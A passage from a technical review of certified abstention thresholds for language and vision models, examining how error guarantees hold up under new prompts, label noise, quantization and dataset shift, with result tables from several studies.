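Salem and colleagues tested how much of the gain comes from the groups and how much from answering fewer questions. They set a single threshold to match the hierarchy's coverage and compared how often the worst difficulty band missed its target under each method. For Qwen, the rate was 1.0% with either method. The two methods were almost equal in five of six comparisons, and only Gemma on the harder mix did noticeably better with the hierarchy (5.4%, against 8.6% with the single threshold).

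This is expected when the groups are bands of the score itself. At 47.8% coverage, the hierarchy answers roughly all the easy questions and some of the medium ones, and a stricter single threshold selects nearly the same set. Groups defined by subject might benefit more from separate thresholds. The hierarchy does find a safe level of coverage automatically, whereas the single threshold was set to match the hierarchy's coverage.

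The hierarchy was less useful on MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with up to ten options per question. Qwen and Gemma got more than 56% of its questions wrong, and both abstained on almost every question. Llama's coverage fell from 9.1% with a single threshold to 2.7% with the hierarchy, and the error rate in its worst group still exceeded the target by 1.4 points on average. A model that abstains on every question in a group can't exceed the target there, so worst-group results mean little without the coverage.

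### New prompts

A new prompt can change both a model's answers and its confidence. Salem and colleagues chose thresholds with an ordinary prompt, then applied them to ARC-Challenge questions asked with a step-by-step reasoning prompt or with formal academic wording. They also chose new thresholds using examples from each new prompt. Each cell gives risk and coverage in percent.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Reasoning, old threshold | Reasoning, new threshold | Formal, old threshold | Formal, new threshold |
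|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.3 / 86.9 | 20.3 / 67.4 | 6.7 / 36.0 | 7.8 / 90.0 | 7.8 / 90.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7 / 72.9 | 4.3 / 52.5 | 7.5 / 64.0 | 9.9 / 81.2 | 7.4 / 76.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 7.3 / 52.1 | 4.8 / 35.4 | 7.1 / 46.0 | 6.2 / 50.4 | 7.3 / 59.9 |

With the reasoning prompt, coverage fell by 17 to 20 points for every model. Qwen's error rate nearly tripled, while the other two models became more accurate on the questions they answered. Because coverage fell by similar amounts, the abstention rate alone could not have shown which model had failed.

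Qwen's confidence must have become a less reliable guide to accuracy under the reasoning prompt, because a fifth of the answers that met the old confidence threshold were wrong. Salem and colleagues explain the failure differently, saying that the prompt made the model less certain and so the old threshold let through questions on which it was unsure. But lower certainty alone would have caused fewer answers to pass a fixed threshold.

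New thresholds brought all the error rates below 10%, but Qwen lost nearly half of its remaining coverage. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning prompt had made the old thresholds too strict, and new ones raised coverage by about 11 points. The table gives mean risks but not violation rates, so there could be many individual violations even where the mean is below 10%, as with Llama's 9.9% on the formal prompt.

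### Wrong labels and compressed models

Errors in the validation labels can also move a threshold. Salem and colleagues flipped a random share of the labels from right to wrong or the reverse, then chose a single threshold for Qwen as before:

| Labels flipped | Coverage | Mean risk | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 6.5% | 6% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 2.8% | 0% |
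| 10% | 8.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

Random label flips make the rule stricter because most confident answers are right, so most flips turn a right answer into an apparent error. If a share η of labels is flipped and the real error rate is r, the apparent rate is η + r(1 − 2η). With 5% flipped, a threshold that passes only if its apparent rate is at most about 7% can have a real rate of at most 2% to 3%. With 10% flipped, even a perfect system appears to have a 10% error rate, so a threshold can pass only by luck.

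This makes random noise a fairly safe kind of labelling error. A lenient grader that marks wrong answers as right would have the opposite effect, because it would lower the apparent error rate and allow a threshold that is too loose.

Companies often compress models by storing their weights with fewer bits, which is called quantization. Salem and colleagues reduced the weights from 16 bits to 8 and then 4, and chose a new threshold for each compressed model. The mean risk stayed at 7.0% or lower, but at 4 bits coverage fell from 84.9% to 75.6% for Qwen and from 29.4% to 5.8% for Gemma. Because the thresholds were new, the experiment doesn't show whether one chosen before compression would still meet its error target afterward. They recommend choosing the threshold again whenever the precision changes.

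### New questions and few labels

Salem and colleagues compared validation data from an old dataset with varying numbers of labelled examples from a new one. The table gives Llama's coverage, in percent, with MMLU-Pro as the old dataset and ARC-Challenge as the new one.

| Validation data | No new labels | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro only | 28.8 | 28.8 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
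| MMLU-Pro, reweighted to resemble ARC | 37.8 | 37.8 | 37.7 | 37.7 | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| New ARC labels only | 0 | 0 | 27.7 | 55.9 | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| Both pooled | 28.8 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 35.8 | 38.6 | 41.7 |

With 100 or more new labels, setting the threshold on those labels alone gave much higher coverage than pooling them with the old data, because the harder MMLU-Pro questions in the old data made the threshold stricter. The table contains no error rates, so it doesn't show whether any of these thresholds met the target.

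Some of the zero-coverage results in this experiment also don't show whether thresholds transfer. No threshold could be certified for Qwen or Gemma on MMLU-Pro, so there was none to apply to ARC-Challenge, and both models had zero coverage there. Salem and colleagues instead attribute this to differences between the datasets. They also tried to transfer thresholds from NQ Open, a set of questions from web searches, to TriviaQA. Coverage was zero with every method, even with 500 TriviaQA labels and no NQ Open data, so the obstacle was meeting a 10% error target on TriviaQA.

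The zero with 25 new labels follows from the binomial bound. If the true risk were exactly 10%, a model would answer 25 questions without an error with probability

0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.072

which is above the 5% tolerance. Even a perfect record on 25 questions therefore can't certify the target. With 29 questions the probability is 0.047, so 29 error-free answers are enough, provided that somebody fixed the threshold beforehand. One error raises the requirement to 46 answers, and two errors raise it to 61.

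By the formula in Balaji's analysis, dividing δ among five groups raises the minimum number of confident answers needed, if none are wrong, from 29 to 44. Dividing it among 100 thresholds raises the minimum to 73. The rule therefore reached 27.7% coverage with 50 labels only because it did not correct for its search over thresholds. Getting 73 confident answers usually takes considerably more than 73 labels, because the system answers only some of the labeled questions. If any of those answers are wrong, even more labels are needed.

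## Thresholds carried to a different dataset

Salem and colleagues moved thresholds from one question set to another and reported how many questions the models answered, but not how many answers were wrong. Three other studies from 2026 measured errors after such a move, in systems that find objects in photographs, write long factual texts and answer trivia questions. Their results ranged from the target holding in 98% of trials to nearly half of the answers being wrong under a rule meant to allow at most a quarter.

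### From RefCOCO to Objects365

A grounding model takes an image and a description of an object and returns the coordinates of a box around that object. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed an abstention score for such models in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*. They count an answer as wrong if its box's overlap with the correct box is less than half the total area the two boxes cover.

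The score has two parts, both computed from the model's internal state. One predicts how much the box would move if the model saw a shifted image or gave a second, randomly sampled answer. The other extracts a rough box from the internal state just before the model writes its answer, and measures how much it differs from the box the model then writes. Neither part needs labels for a new model or dataset, so labelled examples are needed only to set the threshold.

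Fixed-sequence testing selected each threshold from 41 candidates, the strictest of which keeps about 20% of answers, with a tolerance of δ = 10%. When the validation and test items came from the same source, the selected thresholds missed their error target in 1.2% to 7.1% of 1,000 random splits, depending on the model, the test set and the number of labels. The same method then set thresholds with an 8% target on RefCOCO, a set of object descriptions for everyday photographs, and these were applied to about 1,000 items from another image collection, Objects365. They missed the target in 68% and 78% of splits for two Qwen2.5-VL models but in 2% for Qwen3-VL-4B.

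Ranking quality doesn't seem to explain the difference. After Cui and colleagues retrained the score on unlabelled Objects365 images, it ranked the two models' answers on that dataset almost equally well, with an AUC of 0.758 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.762 for Qwen3-VL-4B. Yet one model missed its target in at least 68% of splits and the other in 2%.

All 1,000 splits used the same Objects365 items for testing, so only the threshold varied between them. The violation rates don't measure how far the error exceeded its target. Qwen3-VL-4B's 2% violation rate also doesn't measure how many answers the model gave, because a split in which no threshold passes counts as having no violation.

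Object size probably changed what the score means. The rough box is accurate only to about a tenth of the image's width, so it may barely overlap the written box for a small object, even when the written box is right. Cui and colleagues found that at most 1.5% of the boxes on RefCOCO and its sister datasets were narrower than twice the rough box's typical error, compared with 60% to 67% on Objects365. Strong disagreement between the two boxes is therefore a much weaker sign of a mistake on Objects365. This alone would tend to make the system abstain too often, so the missed error targets must have another cause, such as more frequent errors at the same score.

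### From LongFact to FactScore

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) studies long answers that mix right and wrong claims. Its system splits an answer into single claims and prompts the language model for its confidence in each. If the confidence is below the threshold, the system tries vaguer versions of the claim, such as a birth year instead of the exact date, and removes the claim only if no version passes.

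For each calibration claim, the method finds the lowest threshold at which the surviving version is correct. For a 10% target, it then chooses a single threshold high enough for about 90% of the claims. Raising the threshold never makes a correct claim wrong, because a vaguer version of a true claim is also true. Removed claims count as successes, so the guarantee limits the share of all original claims that end up wrong. This is more lenient than selective risk, which is the share of wrong claims among those that remain.

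Goren and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-30B Thinking. They used 76 questions from LongFact, which covers 38 subjects, and prompts from FactScore, which asks for biographies of 183 people. In their main experiments, each calibration set contained 30% of the prompts. For LongFact, that is about 23 answers with roughly 60 related claims each.

They then applied LongFact thresholds to FactScore. The average risk was further from the target than on LongFact, but they describe it as "broadly aligned" with the target, especially when the target was low. This is the most encouraging of the three studies, but the average covers all five models, so it may hide some models exceeding the target while others fall below it. Judging by the area under each model's risk–coverage curve, FactScore was harder than LongFact for four of the models and easier for GPT-5.2, so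 a LongFact threshold could be too loose for the four and too strict for GPT-5.2.

### Between TriviaQA and PopQA

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, applied thresholds chosen on TriviaQA to PopQA, and vice versa. Both are sets of short factual questions. TriviaQA covers general trivia, and PopQA covers subjects that range from famous to obscure. Moon tested 12 versions of open language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

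After each answer, Moon asked the model in a fresh chat whether the answer was correct and used the probability of a "yes" as the raw score. These probabilities were unreliable, so Moon used labelled questions to fit a rising curve that converts each raw score into the share of answers with that score that are correct. The system answers when this corrected probability is above 75%. If the correction is accurate, each answer it gives has less than a 25% chance of being wrong, so the selective risk is also below 25%.

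Moon reports scores instead of error rates. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, so a system that always abstains averages 0.75. The score above that level is

coverage × (accuracy − 0.75)

With the correction fitted on TriviaQA, the models answered 29% of PopQA questions and scored 0.066 below 0.75. Their accuracy was therefore 0.75 − 0.066/0.29, or about 52%. The same calculation gives the other error rates:

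| Correction fitted on | Tested on | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 29% | about 48% |
| PopQA | TriviaQA | 11% | about 11% |
| Both | Both | 17% | 18% |

Moon fitted each transferred correction on 500 questions and tested it on 250. In the last row, the correction and the test used different questions from the same mixture, and the selective risk stayed below 25%. The TriviaQA correction let the models answer far too many PopQA questions, while the PopQA correction made them abstain too often on TriviaQA. Salem and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the direction of transfer between easy and hard science questions.

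Excess caution doesn't always lower the score much. With a 50% cutoff, the PopQA correction scored 0.142 points above constant abstention on TriviaQA, while the TriviaQA correction scored about 0.01 points below constant abstention on PopQA.

The correction curve never falls, so it cannot reverse the order of two questions. Using a different curve therefore only moves the cutoff on the raw score. A cutoff that picked out answers with a 75% chance of being right on TriviaQA let through much less reliable answers on PopQA. Moon notes that the two datasets differ in topic, difficulty and popularity, so the experiment can't show which of these matters most.

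### The same ranking with different error rates

A threshold keeps its error target if the answers above it are wrong equally often on both datasets. Ranking quality doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions from dataset A and 1,000 from dataset B:

| Confidence | A: right | A: wrong | A: running error rate | B: right | B: wrong | B: running error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
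| High | 400 | 20 | 4.8% | 300 | 40 | 11.8% |
| Medium | 240 | 60 | 11.1% | 180 | 120 | 25.0% |
| Low | 160 | 120 | 20.0% | 120 | 240 | 40.0% |

In both datasets, the model has high confidence in 50% of its right answers, medium confidence in 30% and low confidence in 20%. For wrong answers, the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. The AUC is therefore 0.76 in both, counting ties as half. The only difference is that the model makes twice as many mistakes on B.

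With a 12% target, the uncertified rule applied to A accepts answers with high or medium confidence, for an error rate of 11.1%. The same threshold gives an error rate of 25% on B, more than twice the target. Applied to B, the rule accepts only answers with high confidence. On A, that threshold gives an error rate of 4.8% and 42% coverage, although the system could have answered 72% of the questions within the target.

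The odds of an error among the accepted answers make the cause explicit:

odds of error = (wrong answers / right answers) × (share of wrong answers accepted / share of right answers accepted)

Both ratios in the first factor and both shares in the second come from the whole dataset, including questions on which the system would abstain. The AUC depends only on how the shares in the second factor change with the threshold. At medium confidence and above, the second factor is 0.4/0.8 on both datasets, but the first is 200/800 on A and 400/600 on B. The second factor can also change between datasets, for instance if a model is more confident on a new topic without being more accurate.

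In an early study of the problem, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang took a model trained on questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on mixtures of those questions and questions from other datasets. With a separate error predictor, trained partly on answers to questions from another dataset, the model could answer 56% of questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% using its own probabilities. Both figures are the highest coverage any threshold could achieve on the test set at that accuracy, so they measure only how well each method ranks answers by how likely they are to be correct.

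### New labels

The most direct remedy is to label some of the new data and choose the threshold again. The error guarantee then needs no assumptions about the old dataset, but it does assume that the labelled examples are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive, and that those inputs don't change later.

The same-source tests by Cui and colleagues give an idea of how many labels are needed to choose a threshold. Without abstaining, the models got 12% to 14% of the items wrong, and the target was 10%. With 200 labels, fixed-sequence testing found a threshold in 62% to 100% of splits, and average coverage was 41% to 72%. With 400 labels, it found one in at least 98% of splits, and coverage rose to between 81% and 89%. A model with a much higher error rate on its new data would need more labels, because it would answer fewer of the labeled items confidently.

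If the new data has no labels yet, other datasets can stand in for it. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which describes an abstention method for language models, certifies one threshold on ordinary data and another on two stand-in datasets. The system applies the stricter threshold to inputs that it can't match to a known source, and to all inputs after an alarm signals that the data has changed. A detected shift can therefore only make the system more cautious. But results on the stand-in datasets don't guarantee that answers above the stricter threshold will meet the error target on the new data.

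### Reweighting the old examples

Sometimes the new data contain the same kinds of input in different proportions. Labels from the old data can then be enough, if someone gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, turn this idea into a guarantee. Each input x gets a weight

w(x) = (density of x in the new data) / (density of x in the old data)

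Rejection sampling keeps each old example with probability w(x)/b, where w(x) is the example's weight and b is the largest possible weight, and discards the rest. The remaining examples behave like independent draws from the new data, so an exact binomial bound applies to them.

In the earlier MRI example, half of the validation scans came from infants and half from adults, but only 5% of the real patients were infants. An infant's scan gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and an adult's gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. With 1,000 labelled scans, the method keeps all 500 from adults and about 26 from infants, so infants make up about 5% of the kept scans. Park and colleagues use the method for sets of possible labels, but a certified rule for abstention could use the same scans.

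The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **Unchanged labels for a given input.** An input must have the same chance of each label in both datasets. This condition is called covariate shift.
- **Overlap.** Every kind of input in the new data must also occur in the old data. Reweighting can't help with a kind of question that the validation set lacks, such as the adversarial questions that Dancette and colleagues mixed into their test sets.
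- **Bounded weights.** From m old examples, about m/b remain. If a kind of input makes up 1% of the old data and half of the new data, its weight is 50, and 1,000 labelled examples shrink to about 20.
- **Known weights.** People usually have to estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs. Park and colleagues therefore use a range for each weight and guard against the worst case within those ranges. This works if the ranges contain the true weights, which in turn requires the densities to be fairly smooth.

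On nine shifts built from the image datasets DomainNet and ImageNet, their method stayed within its error limit, while existing methods did not.

If the weights use the whole question, the first assumption is quite safe for a fixed model that always gives the same answer to the same question. But two datasets may have almost no questions in common, and densities over whole questions are very hard to estimate. Weights that use only a few summary features are easier to estimate, but questions with the same features may have different error rates in the two datasets.

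Reweighting by confidence score alone can fail badly. In the example above, B has 340 high-confidence and 300 medium-confidence answers. Reweighting assumes that A's error rates for these bands, 4.8% and 20%, also apply to B, so it predicts about 76 errors in 640 answers, or 11.9%. That is just within the 12% target, but the true rate is 25%.

We would get the right result here if we assumed instead that correct and wrong answers each keep their own distribution of scores and only the overall error rate e changes. The share of high-confidence answers is then 0.5 − 0.4e. On B this share is 34%, which gives e = 40% without new labels, and the odds formula then gives the true 25%. This is a form of label shift, which Park and colleagues distinguish from covariate shift. Both calculations use the same unlabelled scores from B. Those scores don't show which calculation is right, but a random sample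 of labels from B would.

### Using old data to tighten a bound

Basu combines a few labels from the new data with error rates from an older dataset. The method builds on the betting bound of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, in which a gambler bets that errors are rarer than some rate R. The size of each bet depends on the gambler's current estimate of the error rate. With no prior information, that estimate starts at 50%, and the first 20 or so examples mostly serve to correct it.

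Basu's version, Transfer-Informed Betting, starts its estimate with the old dataset's error rate at the same threshold. After t new examples, the old rate has a weight of 50/(50 + t), so the old and new data count equally after 50 new examples.

The bound holds even if the datasets have nothing in common, because the gambler still decides each stake before seeing the example. A misleading old dataset leads to poor bets and a looser bound, but it doesn't raise the chance of a false certificate above δ. The signs in Basu's printed proof are inconsistent, but this argument supports the same conclusion. The new labels must still be a random sample of the data the system will run on.

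Basu tested the method on NyayaBench, a set of 280 requests to AI assistants. The requests fall into 20 categories, and Basu used 134 for validation and 146 for testing. The old dataset, MASSIVE, had 1,102 requests in 8 categories. As before, Basu's risk is the number of wrong answers as a share of all requests. The table gives coverage for δ = 10%, with fixed-sequence testing for every bound.

| Bound | 5% target | 10% target | 15% target | 20% target |
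|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0% | 3.4% | 18.5% | 26.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 5.5% | 18.5% | 23.3% | 32.9% |
| Ordinary betting | 5.5% | 18.5% | 26.0% | 41.1% |
| Transfer-Informed Betting | 6.9% | 18.5% | 26.0% | 41.1% |

Basu's abstract highlights 18.5% coverage at a 10% target, a 5.4-fold improvement over Hoeffding's bound. Ordinary betting and Clopper–Pearson both reach 18.5% without the old data. Across these four targets, the old data help only at 5%, where they raise coverage from 5.5% to 6.9%, or from 8 to 10 of the 146 test requests. A single split can't show whether a difference of two requests would recur.

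The datasets may also have been too different for much of a gain. The classifier got 44% of NyayaBench requests wrong but fewer than 10% of MASSIVE requests.

A second method in the same paper uses the old data in a PAC-Bayes bound, which penalises differences between the old and new error rates. It certified a 10% target with as few as 15 labelled requests, but a valid bound at this tolerance needs at least 22, even if no answers are wrong. The printed formula has a free parameter, and raising it pushes the bound towards zero when the sample contains no errors, however small the sample.
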